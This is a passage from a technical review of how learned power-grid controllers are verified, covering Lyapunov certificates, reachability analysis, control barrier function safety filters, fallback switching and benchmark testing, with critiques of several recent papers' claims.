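For example, let an angle deviation x and its speed v follow dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −4x − v. The candidate V = x² + v² has the derivative −6xv − 2v². At x = 1 and v = −1 this equals +4, so V rises there and the candidate fails. After training on that point, the learner might arrive at V = 4x² + xv + v². This equals (v + x/2)² + 3.75x², so it is positive everywhere except at the operating point. Its derivative is −V, so it also decreases everywhere except at that point.

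The system was stable all along, so the counterexample refuted only the first candidate function. If the loop never finishes, the evaluator learns nothing about the controller. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the small regions that earlier neural methods could prove to such false counterexamples. Outside its training region, V's gradient becomes erratic, and the checker reports states from which the grid would recover.

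Once V passes the check, the proven part of the region of attraction is the largest level set, V ≤ c, that lies entirely within the checked region. Trajectories that start elsewhere in the checked region may leave it, as with Cui and colleagues' 90-degree limit. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (Koike and Qian, 2025) states the theorem in a form that, read literally, overlooks this. Its method fits a quadratic V to recorded trajectories, which helps when a manufacturer does not disclose an inverter's equations. However, it estimates the size of the region of attraction by random sampling, so the result is not a proof.

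Some methods build part of the conditions into V. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, use

V = ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖² + k · log(1 + (Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ*))²)

where φ is a neural network and x* the operating point. V is zero at x* and never negative, so training only has to make it decrease. Lu and colleagues say that the second term makes V positive everywhere else, but deviations of +1 and −1 cancel in the sum. V can then be zero away from the operating point if φ gives the same output for both states. Summing the squares would fix this. A sound check would also catch the error, because V cannot decrease from a state where it is already at its minimum. Their method derives the controller from V's gradient. An evaluator who receives a finished controller has to keep π fixed and train only V.

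### Checkers and the cost of a grid

A satisfiability solver looks for a state in the region at which V does not decrease. A typical solver divides the region into boxes, discards every box in which interval bounds rule out a violation, and splits the rest further. If no box is left, the condition holds throughout the region. Lu and colleagues object that users must rewrite the neural network, its derivative and the system's equations in basic operations, and that these solvers usually run only on ordinary processors. Bound propagation also divides the region and discards boxes, but it uses tighter linear bounds and can run on graphics processors. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

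A Lipschitz grid check evaluates dV/dt only at grid points and uses a limit on how fast it can change between them. Suppose dV/dt changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within a distance τ of a grid point. If dV/dt is below −Lτ at every grid point, it is negative throughout the region. Liu and colleagues use this method and calculate L from bounds on the steepness of the dynamics and of V's gradient.

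The check needs no solver, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of states. With 50 points per axis, two states need 2,500 points and ten need 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a million points per second. The required margin also grows with the number of states. If each axis runs from −1 to 1, the farthest state is 0.028 from a grid point in two dimensions and 0.063 in ten. With L = 5, V must therefore decrease at a rate of at least 0.14 in two dimensions and 0.32 in ten. Even the simplest model of the 39-bus New England power grid has about 20 states, two for each of its ten generators.

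This check always fails near the operating point, because dV/dt is zero there and cannot be below a negative margin. Liu and colleagues' published condition has no exception for this, so the states closest to the operating point need a separate argument. The numerical tolerance of solvers causes similar trouble, and many methods leave out a small ball around the operating point. Lu and colleagues warn that omitting the ball can produce false certificates. A controller with slightly negative damping could pass the check everywhere outside the ball and still sustain a small, permanent oscillation inside it. An evaluator can close the gap by computing the eigenvalues at the operating point and bounding the linearisation error over a region that contains the whole ball.

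### Enclosing all trajectories

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, an enclosure that contains every state the system could reach under any permitted disturbance. It requires no Lyapunov function. If the enclosure never touches a forbidden state, every trajectory from the starting set is safe for the time covered. If it does touch one, the result is "unknown", because the enclosure also contains states the system cannot reach.

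A common shape for these sets is the zonotope, which consists of all points

c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are called generators (unrelated to power plants). Two generators in a plane make a parallelogram. Zonotopes suit this task because a linear step maps one exactly onto another: one multiplies c and every gᵢ by the same matrix. To add a disturbance, one appends its generators to the list.

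Albustami and colleagues apply this to grid models that keep the network equations. At each step, their software linearises the model at the centre of the set, eliminates the bus voltages with the linearised power balance and moves the zonotope forward. It then adds a box large enough to cover the errors of both linearisations.

The enclosure can grow even when the true set does not, for several reasons:

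- Simple shapes fit badly. Suppose an undamped oscillation turns a square of states by 45 degrees per step. Enclosing the result in an upright square multiplies its width by √2 each time, so after one full turn it is 16 times as wide as the true set. A zonotope turns without growing. However, each step adds generators, so the software must regularly replace many small ones with a box, which brings back some of this growth. Albustami and colleagues keep at most 50 generators per state variable.
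- Linearisation errors grow with the square of the set's width. Suppose a step changes the half-width r to 0.9r + 2r². A set that starts at 0.04 shrinks, while one that starts at 0.06 grows without limit, even if the true system is stable. Splitting the starting set helps but multiplies the work.
- The calculation may lose the link between state and command. Let x_new = x + u with u = −0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it ends between −0.5 and 0.5. A calculation that only knows that u lies somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5 gives −1.5 to 1.5.

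This last loss can be worth accepting for a learned controller. In one of Albustami and colleagues' two calculation modes, the command can take any value within its limits at any time. If the enclosure is still safe, the result holds for any controller that respects those limits, including a retrained one. This mode cannot verify a controller that the grid needs for stability, because the calculation leaves out everything useful the controller does.

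The disturbances also need to be chosen carefully. Albustami and colleagues at first limited the load and its first few derivatives separately. For one load ramp, those limits allowed the fourth derivative to stay at its peak for 1.5 seconds, which would change the load by about 4,000 times its nominal value. They then restricted the load to a planned ramp with a forecast error of about 1%.

### Grid sizes and benchmarks

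| System | What the enclosure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Uncertain starting states, 25 s in steps of 0.1 s | *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment* (2017) |
| 30 buses | Transient stability, varying renewable output, voltage limits | Earlier work that Albustami and colleagues cite |
| Four generators in two areas | 2% load ramp, 1.5 s; voltages stay at least 0.013 per unit inside their limits | Albustami and colleagues |
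| 39 buses, ten generators | 2% load ramp, 2.5 s; frequency stays within 0.1 Hz of nominal | Albustami and colleagues |
| 39 buses | Bounded changes in load and generation over several seconds | *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) |

These grids are far smaller than the 9,241-bus European model on which researchers have tested learned dispatch. The 39-bus calculation by Albustami and colleagues took about eight minutes to cover 2.5 seconds of grid time. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the equations symbolically, which took seconds with about 60 network variables and minutes with about 170. It did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid with about 600 variables. One way to handle larger grids is to divide them into parts and verify each part for any behaviour of its neighbours within stated bounds. *Beyond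 Binary Controllability* (2026) traces this approach through two dissertations on power systems.

The Jordan-transformation method takes only about 0.1 seconds. A Jordan transformation separates a linear system into its modes, so a guarantee based on it would cover small deviations better than severe faults.

The events in the table are also mild. Neither of Albustami and colleagues' certificates covers a short circuit or the loss of a generator, so they don't establish even N-1 security. The certified load ramps are so gentle that the grid's ordinary controls may have handled them alone. The certificates' formulation allows a learned controller in the loop, but the certified cases used conventional controllers.

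A calculation over a limited time does not show what happens afterwards. If the final enclosure lies inside a proven region of attraction, every trajectory also returns to the operating point. An enclosure that keeps shrinking towards that point gives the same assurance, and the 2017 study used its 25-second calculation in this way. The study also compared its bound on rotor frequency with the highest value in random simulations. The gap between them shows how far the bound could exceed the true maximum.

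*Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems* (Althoff, 2022) provides a tool that turns a description of a grid into verification problems for comparing methods. The problems cover transient stability, regions of attraction, and robustness to uncertain demand and production. An annual competition for verification software uses one of them, which models a 14-bus grid during and after a fault. *ARCH COMP TSPS25 Benchmark* (maxPerschl) gives its equations. Because the grid is small, good results on it are weak evidence that a method would work on a national grid.

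### What "certified" and "verified" can mean

Published papers use "stability" and "safety" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a Lyapunov proof over a region, which shows that every starting state in the region returns to the operating point, provided the model is correct and the checker's bounds are valid.

Liu and colleagues start from such a proof and enlarge the region with a statistical model. For a single inverter with two states, the proven core fills 13.8% of a test window in which both deviations range from −1 to 1. They search for V only in a ball of radius 0.5, so the core could not have filled more than 19.6% of the window.

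Outside the core, a Gaussian process learns from simulations in which each starting state counts as 1 if the system recovers and 0 if it does not. The method accepts a state when the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ satisfy

μ − 3σ ≥ 0.9

and the state connects to the core through other accepted states. New simulations start where σ is large and μ is above 0.5, so the accepted region grows outwards from the core. With fewer than 50 simulations, it reached 44.6% of the window. For four inverters with six states, it grew from an average of 4.0% to 17.8% of two-dimensional slices through the state space, with 220 simulations. A simulation at every point of a comparable grid would have taken about 1.1 billion runs.

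Liu and colleagues also call the enlarged region certified, but outside the core its stability is only predicted. The three standard deviations apply to each state separately, and they give the intended confidence only if stability varies as smoothly as the Gaussian process assumes. A thin unstable region between two simulated states could go unnoticed. The paper measures the region's size with 100,000 or more random points per window or slice, but doesn't report how many accepted points fail when simulated. Simulating 3,000 new random points from the accepted region would be easy with so few state variables. If none failed, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the region was wrongly accepted.

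The evaluator could also replace part of the prediction with a proof. If a small zonotope of starting states lies in the accepted region and the enclosure of its trajectories ends inside the core, every state in that zonotope provably recovers.

The reported gain also depends on the comparison. For the single inverter, the statistical method's region is 20 times as large as the region from a standard quadratic function, which covers 2.2% of the window. But the model has the same form as the earlier single generator, so the classical energy function applies. With Pₘ = 2 and Pₘₐₓ = 2.5, the rim of the bowl has an energy of 0.426 in this model's units, and the states below it fill about 60% of the window. This region is larger than the one the statistical method accepts, and it is fully proven without simulations. Learned functions are more useful for networks of several inverters with line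 losses, where no simple energy function is available.

The weakest claim is that sampling found no counterexample. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, rely on it for all but small grids. They build an energy function as a sum of neural network outputs, one for each bus, line and pair of buses. Components of the same type share a network, so the function applies to any layout. They check it with a satisfiability solver on small grids, which had 6 to 15 buses at the start of training. On larger grids they only test samples, up to 100 million for each grid of 200 buses or more. Such a grid has at least 200 state variables, and dividing each into just high and low values gives over 10⁶⁰ combinations, so the samples cover almost none of them.

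Han and colleagues argue that success on enough small and medium grids makes validity on the medium ones almost certain. This argument is somewhat persuasive because the same neural networks are used throughout, but their other experiment shows how it can fail. In that experiment, neural networks compute a number for each bus of a microgrid from local data, and the microgrid counts as stable if every number is negative. They trained the networks separately on microgrids with 4, 33 and 123 buses, and each version made no errors on the microgrid it was trained on. When they applied the 4-bus version to the 123-bus microgrid, only 7% of the settings it approved were stable.

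The 123-bus version passed validation with no counterexample among 40,000 approved settings, and the paper calls a condition that passes this test "almost certainly valid". The 123-bus version also worked on both smaller microgrids, but it made errors in 2 of the 42 layouts that researchers created by removing one bus at a time from the 123-bus microgrid.

The clean validation is weaker evidence than it looks, because training continues until a validation succeeds. If one in 40,000 approved settings were unstable, a single validation would have a 37% chance of finding none, and repeated attempts would make a clean result likely. A separate final test on another 40,000 settings avoids this problem, but the condition approves only about 16% of stable settings, so the test checked at most about 6,400 approvals. It found no errors, so the share of approved settings that are unstable is below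 about 0.05% with 95% confidence, for settings drawn in the same way on the same layout.

The low approval rate is still an improvement on a condition derived by hand, which approves under 7% of the stable settings. Anyone who knows all the parameters of a microgrid can avoid both problems by calculating its eigenvalues directly, so the learned condition is useful mainly when each operator knows only its own part.

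### Dynamics that the model leaves out

Even a complete proof applies only to the equations given to the checker. Liu and colleagues describe their simulations as EMT simulations, but in all three test systems the simulator solves the same reduced equations that the proof uses, in which each inverter has an angle, a frequency and a constant voltage. These simulations can expose a mistake in the proof or in the Gaussian process, but not an instability caused by the inverter's inner control loops or current limits, which the model omits.

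A proof can allow for a known amount of model error. In the earlier example, where dV/dt = −V, suppose the true acceleration differs from the model by up to e. This changes dV/dt by at most 2e√V, so V still decreases wherever it is above 4e². With e = 0.1, the state must approach the region where V ≤ 0.04, where the angle deviation is at most about 0.1. The proof no longer shows that the state settles exactly at the operating point.

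Lu and colleagues use the same idea when the system's equations are themselves learned from data. They require dV/dt < −b, with

b ≥ M(ε + K₁δ + K₂δ)

where M is the steepest slope of V, ε the error at the training points, δ the spacing of those points, and K₁ and K₂ describe how fast the true and learned dynamics can change between them. Calculating b requires a bound on the true dynamics, which data alone cannot supply.

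Such a margin covers errors in how the model's variables change over time. A control loop or measurement delay that the model omits has its own state, so its effect depends on what happened earlier. The evaluator can treat that effect as a bounded error only after showing that it stays bounded. Uncertain parameters are easier to include. Han and colleagues let inertia, damping and line strength vary within stated ranges during the search, although each such parameter adds a dimension to the search.

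The test grids are another source of error. *When Gigawatts of Computational Load Disappear* (2026) uses the 39-bus New England model with invented inertia and damping values, and warns that the model is only broadly representative of the region's network. A certificate for that model shows that a method works on a grid of that size, but an operator in New England could not rely on it.

An evaluator can test a certificate against a more detailed model. Albustami and colleagues simulated 50 random trajectories for each certified case and found that all of them stayed inside the enclosure, which is a useful check on the software. Running the same cases in an EMT model with limiters and inner control loops would also check the model behind the certificate. If even one trajectory leaves the enclosure, the certificate does not hold for the detailed model. The evaluator can then repeat the reachability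 calculation with the observed difference between the models added as an extra disturbance. The new certificate is valid for the detailed model only if the true difference never exceeds the added disturbance, which a finite number of simulations cannot prove.

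## Filtering unsafe commands during operation

A safety filter works during operation, unlike a stability proof, which engineers complete before deployment. The filter sits between the learned controller and the equipment, checks each command, and changes any that would let the system approach a limit too fast. Engineers can retrain the controller without redesigning the filter, as long as the equipment is strong enough to carry out the filter's corrections.

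### The barrier condition

Most such filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one. Each command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and the system may approach quickly. At the limit, h is zero and must not fall any further. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

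The filter looks for the command u closest to the proposed command u_prop:

minimise (u − u_prop)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

If the proposed command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. The rate dh/dt usually depends linearly on u, so the filter's problem is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose the frequency of a 50 Hz grid is 0.4 Hz low and must not be more than 0.5 Hz low. Then h is 0.1 Hz, and with α = 2 per second the frequency may fall at no more than 0.2 Hz/s. Under the proposed command it would fall at 0.5 Hz/s. With 25,000 MW s of stored energy, the RoCoF formula gives 0.001 Hz/s for each missing megawatt, so the shortfall is 500 MW. The condition allows a shortfall of only 200 MW, so the filter must add 300 MW. If the 500 MW shortfall persists, the required support grows as h shrinks and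 approaches 500 MW at the limit.

A 200 MW battery cannot meet the condition because it only slows the fall in frequency to 0.3 Hz/s. The frequency may still stay within the limit. If other generators raise their output by 500 MW per second from that moment, the frequency stops falling after 0.6 seconds, having dropped another 0.09 Hz. Without that increase, it crosses the limit in a third of a second.

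The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. If the same 500 MW shortfall begins at nominal frequency and nothing else responds, the frequency reaches the limit after 1 second without the battery. With the 200 MW battery, it takes 1.26 seconds at α = 2 and 1.51 seconds at α = 1. A lower α therefore gives other generators more time to respond, but it also makes the filter override the learned controller more often.

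### Why voltage needs the network equations

Frequency follows a differential equation, whereas in most grid models the bus voltages adjust instantly so that power balances. Many studies eliminate the network equations to get a smaller model. This removes the voltages as well, so a filter based on such a model has no voltage to limit. Albustami and colleagues therefore keep the full differential-algebraic model. With machine and control states x, voltages y and loads w, the balance 0 = g(x, y, w) must hold at every moment, so its rate of change is also zero. This gives

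dy/dt = −(∂g/∂y)⁻¹ · (∂g/∂x · dx/dt + ∂g/∂w · dw/dt)

The filter can now calculate dh/dt for a voltage limit, for example with h = (V − 0.95)(1.05 − V).

A further difficulty is that commands take effect indirectly. The filter adjusts the reference of a voltage regulator or turbine governor, and the change passes through several lags before it reaches the voltage or frequency. The command then does not appear in dh/dt at all. A higher-order barrier handles this by repeating the condition:

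ψ₀ = h, ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁ψ₀, ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂ψ₁, …

The process repeats until the command appears in ψ, and that last ψ must be at least zero. If all the earlier ψ's are non-negative at the start, h stays non-negative.

In the frequency example, suppose the support comes from a turbine and the command sets how fast its power rises. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, the condition becomes

d²h/dt² + 4 · dh/dt + 4h ≥ 0

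When the frequency is 0.1 Hz from the limit and falling at 0.2 Hz/s, the turbine must increase its power by 400 MW per second. If the frequency is falling at 0.5 Hz/s at the same distance from the limit, ψ₁ is negative and the guarantee does not apply. For a fall that fast, the filter must start while the frequency is no more than 0.25 Hz below nominal.

In the tests by Albustami and colleagues, the command appears in the third derivative for frequency limits. For voltage limits, it appears in the fourth derivative on a two-area grid with four generators. It appears in the fifth on the 39-bus grid, because the voltage regulators there have an extra lag. One derivative comes from a low-pass stage that the researchers insert before each reference. Without this stage, the condition would involve the command's rate of change, so an operator would have to install it too.

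The filter also needs the state of the whole grid and, for the 39-bus voltages, every load and its first four time derivatives. A simulator can supply these exactly, but field measurements are unlikely to yield a usable fourth derivative.

### When no command is good enough

So that the optimisation always has a solution, Albustami and colleagues allow each condition to fall short by an amount ξ, called slack, and add a penalty κξ² to the objective. They also give an exact test of whether a condition can be met, which sets every actuator to the limit that helps most. If the condition still fails, no permitted command can satisfy it.

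For the 200 MW battery, the smallest possible slack is 0.1 Hz/s. If the slack never exceeded that value, the frequency would go at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 Hz beyond the limit. But unless other generators help, the slack grows to 0.3 Hz/s by the time the frequency reaches the limit, and keeps growing.

The test covers one condition at a time, so two conditions can each pass it and still require opposite commands. For instance, raising the voltage increases the demand of many loads, which lowers the frequency.

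Because the penalty is squared, a small amount of slack adds almost nothing to it, so the optimisation uses some whenever it has to correct a command, even if the equipment could meet the condition fully. With a fairly high κ, the filter in the example might add 297 MW instead of 300 MW and leave 0.003 Hz/s of slack. The strict guarantee requires zero slack, so it applies only when the filter has nothing to correct. When the filter does correct a command, the evaluator has to rely on the bound, here 0.0015 Hz beyond the limit, and can allow for it by tightening the limit slightly.

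### Results on two test grids

Albustami and colleagues compared simulations with and without the filter. The table shows the worst moment of each run, converted from the published values of h. Voltages are in per unit relative to the band from 0.95 to 1.05, and the frequency limit is 0.5 Hz from the nominal 60 Hz.

| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Two areas, 5% load ramp, voltage filter | 0.007 inside the band | 0.022 inside |
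| Two areas, same ramp, voltage and frequency filter | 0.045 outside | 0.016 inside |
| Two areas, loss of a generator | 0.66 Hz from nominal | 0.62 Hz |
| 39 buses, loss of a generator | 0.25 Hz from nominal | 0.09 Hz |
| 39 buses, 15% load ramp | 0.109 outside | 0.031 outside |
| 39 buses, 20% load ramp | Voltage collapse at 2.61 s | 0.041 outside, no collapse by 3.8 s |

The filter turned a breach into compliance in only one of the six tests. On both 39-bus load ramps, equipment limits prevented compliance. The largest command in each had a norm of 0.316, which corresponds to all ten voltage references being at their limit of 0.1. In the 15% ramp, the filter reduced the worst violation by a factor of 5.6 as measured by h, the figure the paper reports, and reduced the voltage breach itself by a factor of 3.5.

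In two of the comparisons, something besides the filter must differ between runs. In the 39-bus generator loss, the filter sent no commands, yet the frequency deviation differs between the two runs. The two-area tests in the first two rows use the same load ramp, so their results without a filter should match, but one stays inside the band and the other goes far outside it. An evaluator should find out what differs before attributing the improvements to the filter.

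The prevented collapse is the most striking result, but it depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The researchers excluded limiters and switching from the theory and designed the tests to avoid them. On a real grid, a generator that supports a falling voltage for long enough reaches its excitation limiter, which then reduces that support. The simulation ends at 3.8 seconds, before many such limiters would act. To simulate the loss of a generator, the researchers replaced the filter's model at the exact moment of the event. A real filter would use the wrong model until information about the loss reached it.

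The filter may also be too slow. In the 20% ramp, it averaged 15 milliseconds per step, within the 20 available, but took up to 87 milliseconds during the most nonlinear part of the disturbance. The equipment would then have to hold an old command for several steps while the voltage was changing fastest.

The filter also protected the voltage at only seven of the ten generator buses. It cannot protect load buses, which have no voltage actuator, and the theory does not cover buses whose voltage starts outside the band.

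The offline reachability check does not fill these gaps. It assumes that the filter either sends no commands or may send any command within the limits, and never uses the filter's actual decisions. The certificates for 2% load ramps therefore provide no evidence that the filter's corrections work, though they do help to check that the grid stays in the region where the theory applies. The simulations in the table, like the certified cases, used only conventional controllers.

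### Local filters and wrong measurements

A filter that needs the whole grid's state is hard to put into an inverter. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, derive a version that uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. Let s be the amount by which the frequency is falling too fast, which is 0.3 Hz/s in the example. When the frequency is low, the extra power z follows

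ε · dz/dt = −z + max(0, z + k·s)

While z is positive, it keeps rising until s is zero, so it would settle at 300 MW without needing a value for the stored energy. But the gain k still depends on inertia. For a single bus, the proof requires k to be below 2,000 MW per Hz/s in the example, and below 500 if three quarters of the stored energy disconnects.

The researchers tested the filters on the 39-bus grid with five inverters and five synchronous generators, in an EMT simulation that included the inverters' measuring circuits and inner control loops. They raised the load by 525 MW in total and set a tight frequency limit of 0.07 Hz. The frequency at several inverters broke this limit without the filters but stayed within it when they were used. The filters also kept the frequency within the limit with seven inverters and three generators. When the researchers capped the inverters' power,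 two inverters reached the cap, and the frequency at one of them broke the 0.07 Hz limit.

The filter also has to be fast. No breaches occurred with ε up to about 12 milliseconds, but they appeared and grew at higher values, starting at a lower ε in the EMT model than in the simplified one. The researchers leave sampling and delays to future work.

Measurement errors directly affect the condition. In the example, a frequency error of 0.01 Hz changes the required support by 20 MW, and a rate error of 0.1 Hz/s changes it by 100 MW. The rate is the less reliable measurement because calculating it amplifies noise. If an estimator smooths over 10 milliseconds, a jitter of 0.001 Hz can produce a rate error of 0.1 Hz/s. More smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) therefore recommends designing the frequency measurement, the rate estimator and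 the filter together. A faster filter doesn't solve this problem, because Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's bound includes a measurement-error term that remains as ε approaches zero.

A frozen sensor is more dangerous than a noisy one. Its reading shows zero rate of change, so the filter corrects nothing while the frequency falls. If the learned controller uses the same sensor, both fail together. An evaluator should feed the filter frozen, shifted and delayed readings, and check that it detects them or has an independent measurement to compare them with.

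### Learned barriers

For a frequency limit, h can be the distance to the limit. For a more complicated safe set, such as the states from which a grid survives a fault, researchers may train a neural network to represent h. Albustami and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning controller by Zhao, Wang and Yue (2023) whose commands pass through a learned barrier for frequency and voltage. They object that the barrier's validity rests on empirical checks rather than a formal proof.

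A learned barrier can be wrongly positive at an unsafe state, or at a state where no available command meets the condition. Even a barrier that is simply the distance to the limit has the second error if the only support is a 200 MW battery. Random tests can easily miss a small region where either error occurs. As with stability surrogates, a controller that earns more reward near the learned boundary will take the system there more often.

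Proof is possible for small systems. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) implemented a method that trains a ReLU network as a barrier and checks it with a mixed-integer solver, using the same loop of counterexamples and retraining as for Lyapunov functions. For their microgrid experiments, they instead used polynomial barriers derived from a Lyapunov function.

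### Switching to a conventional controller

An operator can hand control to a conventional controller with a safety proof instead of correcting individual commands. Damare and colleagues did this for the inverter of a solar plant in a microgrid. A neural controller normally sets the voltage, and a droop controller is the fallback. Every 3.2 milliseconds, a decision module checks whether the fallback could still keep the voltage within 3% of its reference if the neural controller's command ran for one more period.

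The module predicts h one period η ahead:

ĥ = h + η · dh/dt + (η²/2) · d²h/dt² + …

The module switches if ĥ is at or below λ, a bound on the prediction error. To test whether it switches too early, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the module switched about three periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

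In normal operation with only the solar plant connected, the neural controller reached the target voltage in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the fallback, and the module never had to switch to the fallback in 100 runs. An adversarial search over 100,000 starting states for each of three microgrid layouts found 8, 6 and 5 states from which the neural controller broke the limit. The fallback took over in time in all of them.

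The published proof has two weak points. First, it treats the predicted value at the end of a period as a bound for the whole period, although h could dip below zero and recover before the period ends. Such a dip would be small over 3.2 milliseconds, and checking the lowest predicted value within the period would remove the problem. Second, the researchers calculated λ with a general-purpose optimiser that can stop at a local maximum, so the true error could be larger than the bound.

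A fallback can recover only from the states its proof covers. Damare and colleagues derived a separate barrier for each of their three layouts. If a generator disconnects and the module keeps using the old barrier, it may switch to the fallback too late. The fallback also needs enough power and stored energy. If the learned controller has emptied the battery, a droop controller has no energy to deliver, so the state that the module checks has to include the battery's charge.

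After switching to the fallback, the module needs a rule for when to return control. In Damare and colleagues' design, it waits until h is large enough that it would not reach zero within m more periods at its current rate of change. With m between 2 and 4, the fallback stayed in control for 7 to 19 periods on average, at most about 60 milliseconds. The rule is a heuristic to prevent frequent switching. A bad choice doesn't break the voltage limit, because the module can always switch again, but it can prevent the system from settling.

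Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller stabilises it alone. Suppose one controller turns the state (x, y) into (2y, 0) at each step, and the other turns it into (0, 2x). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. If they take turns, (1, 0) becomes (0, 2) and then (4, 0), so the deviation quadruples every two steps. A working decision module would stop the growth at the limits, but the system would keep oscillating between the two controllers.

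A minimum time between switches prevents this if both controllers have Lyapunov functions. If these functions differ by at most a factor of 4 at any state and each decays at 0.25 per second, as the energy of the earlier generator's swings does, waiting ln(4)/0.25 ≈ 5.5 seconds is enough. The learned controller usually has no proven Lyapunov function, so no waiting time is certain to be enough. The operator can then limit the number of switches per hour and, once the limit is reached, keep the fallback in control until an engineer has found the cause.

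### Within limits but not at rest

A barrier condition does not require the frequency to return to its operating point. With α = 2 and a limit of 0.5 Hz on the deviation, the filter would never act on an undamped oscillation with an amplitude of 0.4 Hz that repeats at 0.2 Hz, the frequency of Iberia's inter-area mode. The frequency can also settle just above the lower limit. If the 500 MW shortfall lasts and a large battery is the only support, the filter holds the frequency near 49.5 Hz by delivering almost 500 MW. A 50 MWh battery can do this for six minutes, and then the frequency falls again at 0.5 Hz/s.

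Conversely, a controller that always brings the frequency back may let it dip too far on the way, which is why Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese add a filter to ordinary frequency control. Albustami and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Cortés on a single controller that enforces both requirements, bringing the frequency back and keeping it within limits. If both hold, a frequency that starts outside the limits also returns within them in finite time.

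To help return the system to its operating point, an engineer can add a condition such as dV/dt ≤ −cV, where V is a Lyapunov function, to the filter's optimisation. When this condition conflicts with the filter's limit, the limit normally takes priority and the return is delayed. The evaluator should test the complete property, including the return to the normal band within five minutes, with the filter switched on, because a stability proof for the learned controller alone does not cover the commands that the filter has changed.

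## Testing in simulation, on hardware and under rare faults

A learned controller, its safety filter and the grid's own protection all act on the same equipment, so an evaluator has to test them together against the complete stability property. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, because a failure often leads to retraining, and the earlier results don't apply to the retrained controller.

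| Stage | What it can reveal that the previous stage cannot |
|---|---|
| Replay of ordinary days | Wrong units, mishandled data gaps, needless commands, conflicts with existing controls |
| Required fault list | Failures in the disturbances that grid rules name, few of which occur on an ordinary day |
| Random sampling | Failures in combinations that nobody listed, and a bound on how common they are |
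| Deliberate search | Failures too rare for random sampling to hit |
| Re-simulation in a more detailed model | Failures caused by limiters, inner control loops and protection logic that the first model omits |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Failures caused by delays, firmware and communication in the real device |

### Ordinary days and public benchmarks

The simplest replay feeds recorded measurements to the learned component and compares its commands with the operators'. However, the recorded measurements don't change in response to the component's commands. If the component would have lowered a voltage setpoint at 9:00, the measurements from 9:05 still reflect the operators' higher setting. A useful replay therefore takes only the loads and the weather from the recording and uses a simulator to calculate the rest.

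Close agreement with recorded commands is also weak evidence of stability. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* that, for earlier neural controllers that imitated a central controller, low error on stored data did not consistently make the grid more resilient to new faults. When every generator acted on local measurements alone, neither type of neural network could stabilise the grid unless the generators with high inertia provided most of the control effort.

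Public benchmarks offer ready-made simulations in which the grid responds to the agent's actions. In the 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, agents had to keep customers supplied and relieve thermal overloads while load and generation varied and an adversary interfered. The 2023 edition also let them curtail renewable output and use storage. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the approaches from these competitions do not assess stability. Grid2Op, a widely used simulator for such agents, models AC power flow, thermal limits, generator constraints and varying loads, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026). In that study, an episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early only if unresolved overloads make the grid collapse. An agent could choose an operating point with negative damping and still complete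 the episode.

Newer benchmarks cover more tasks. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers five, from generation and transmission to a data centre's microgrid, and runs the whole simulation on graphics processors. It scores the agent's return, its safety violations and its behaviour under stress conditions outside the training range. The simulator includes "device dynamics", but that term could also describe a battery's changing charge. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) lists RL2Grid, a benchmark for reinforcement learning in grid operation, and PowerAgentBench-SS, which, according to its title, is limited to steady-state studies.

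An evaluator can check whether a benchmark accounts for stability by giving it an operating point with known negative damping, such as the Oregon–California case after the third line outage. If the score doesn't change, the benchmark belongs to the replay stage, even if its tasks are difficult.

### What a short fault list covers

A required fault list normally contains the loss of each single component and a short circuit at each end of every line, with normal and delayed clearing. It should also include repeated faults and faults that occur while another line is out of service.

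Al-Refai and colleagues' own controller shows how much can be done with a much shorter list. They trained one small neural network for each of the ten generators in the 39-bus New England model to control an energy store next to that generator. Each network's inputs are the generator's speed and angle, the network's own last command, and the speeds of the two generators most strongly coupled to that generator. The training is called "federated" because the researchers repeatedly averaged the ten networks' weights, after which each network readapted to its own generator.

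Each test applies a three-phase short circuit at one bus, and protection clears it by opening a line there. The researchers used five of these faults in training and kept three for the test. Each of the eight faults is run with clearing times of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 seconds, for a total of 24 trials.

| Controller | Trials stabilised | Average time to stabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, own measurements and two neighbours' speeds | 24 of 24 | 12.0 s |
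| Conventional, with the whole grid's state | 24 of 24 | 43.2 s |
| Conventional, own measurements only | 0 of 24 | – |

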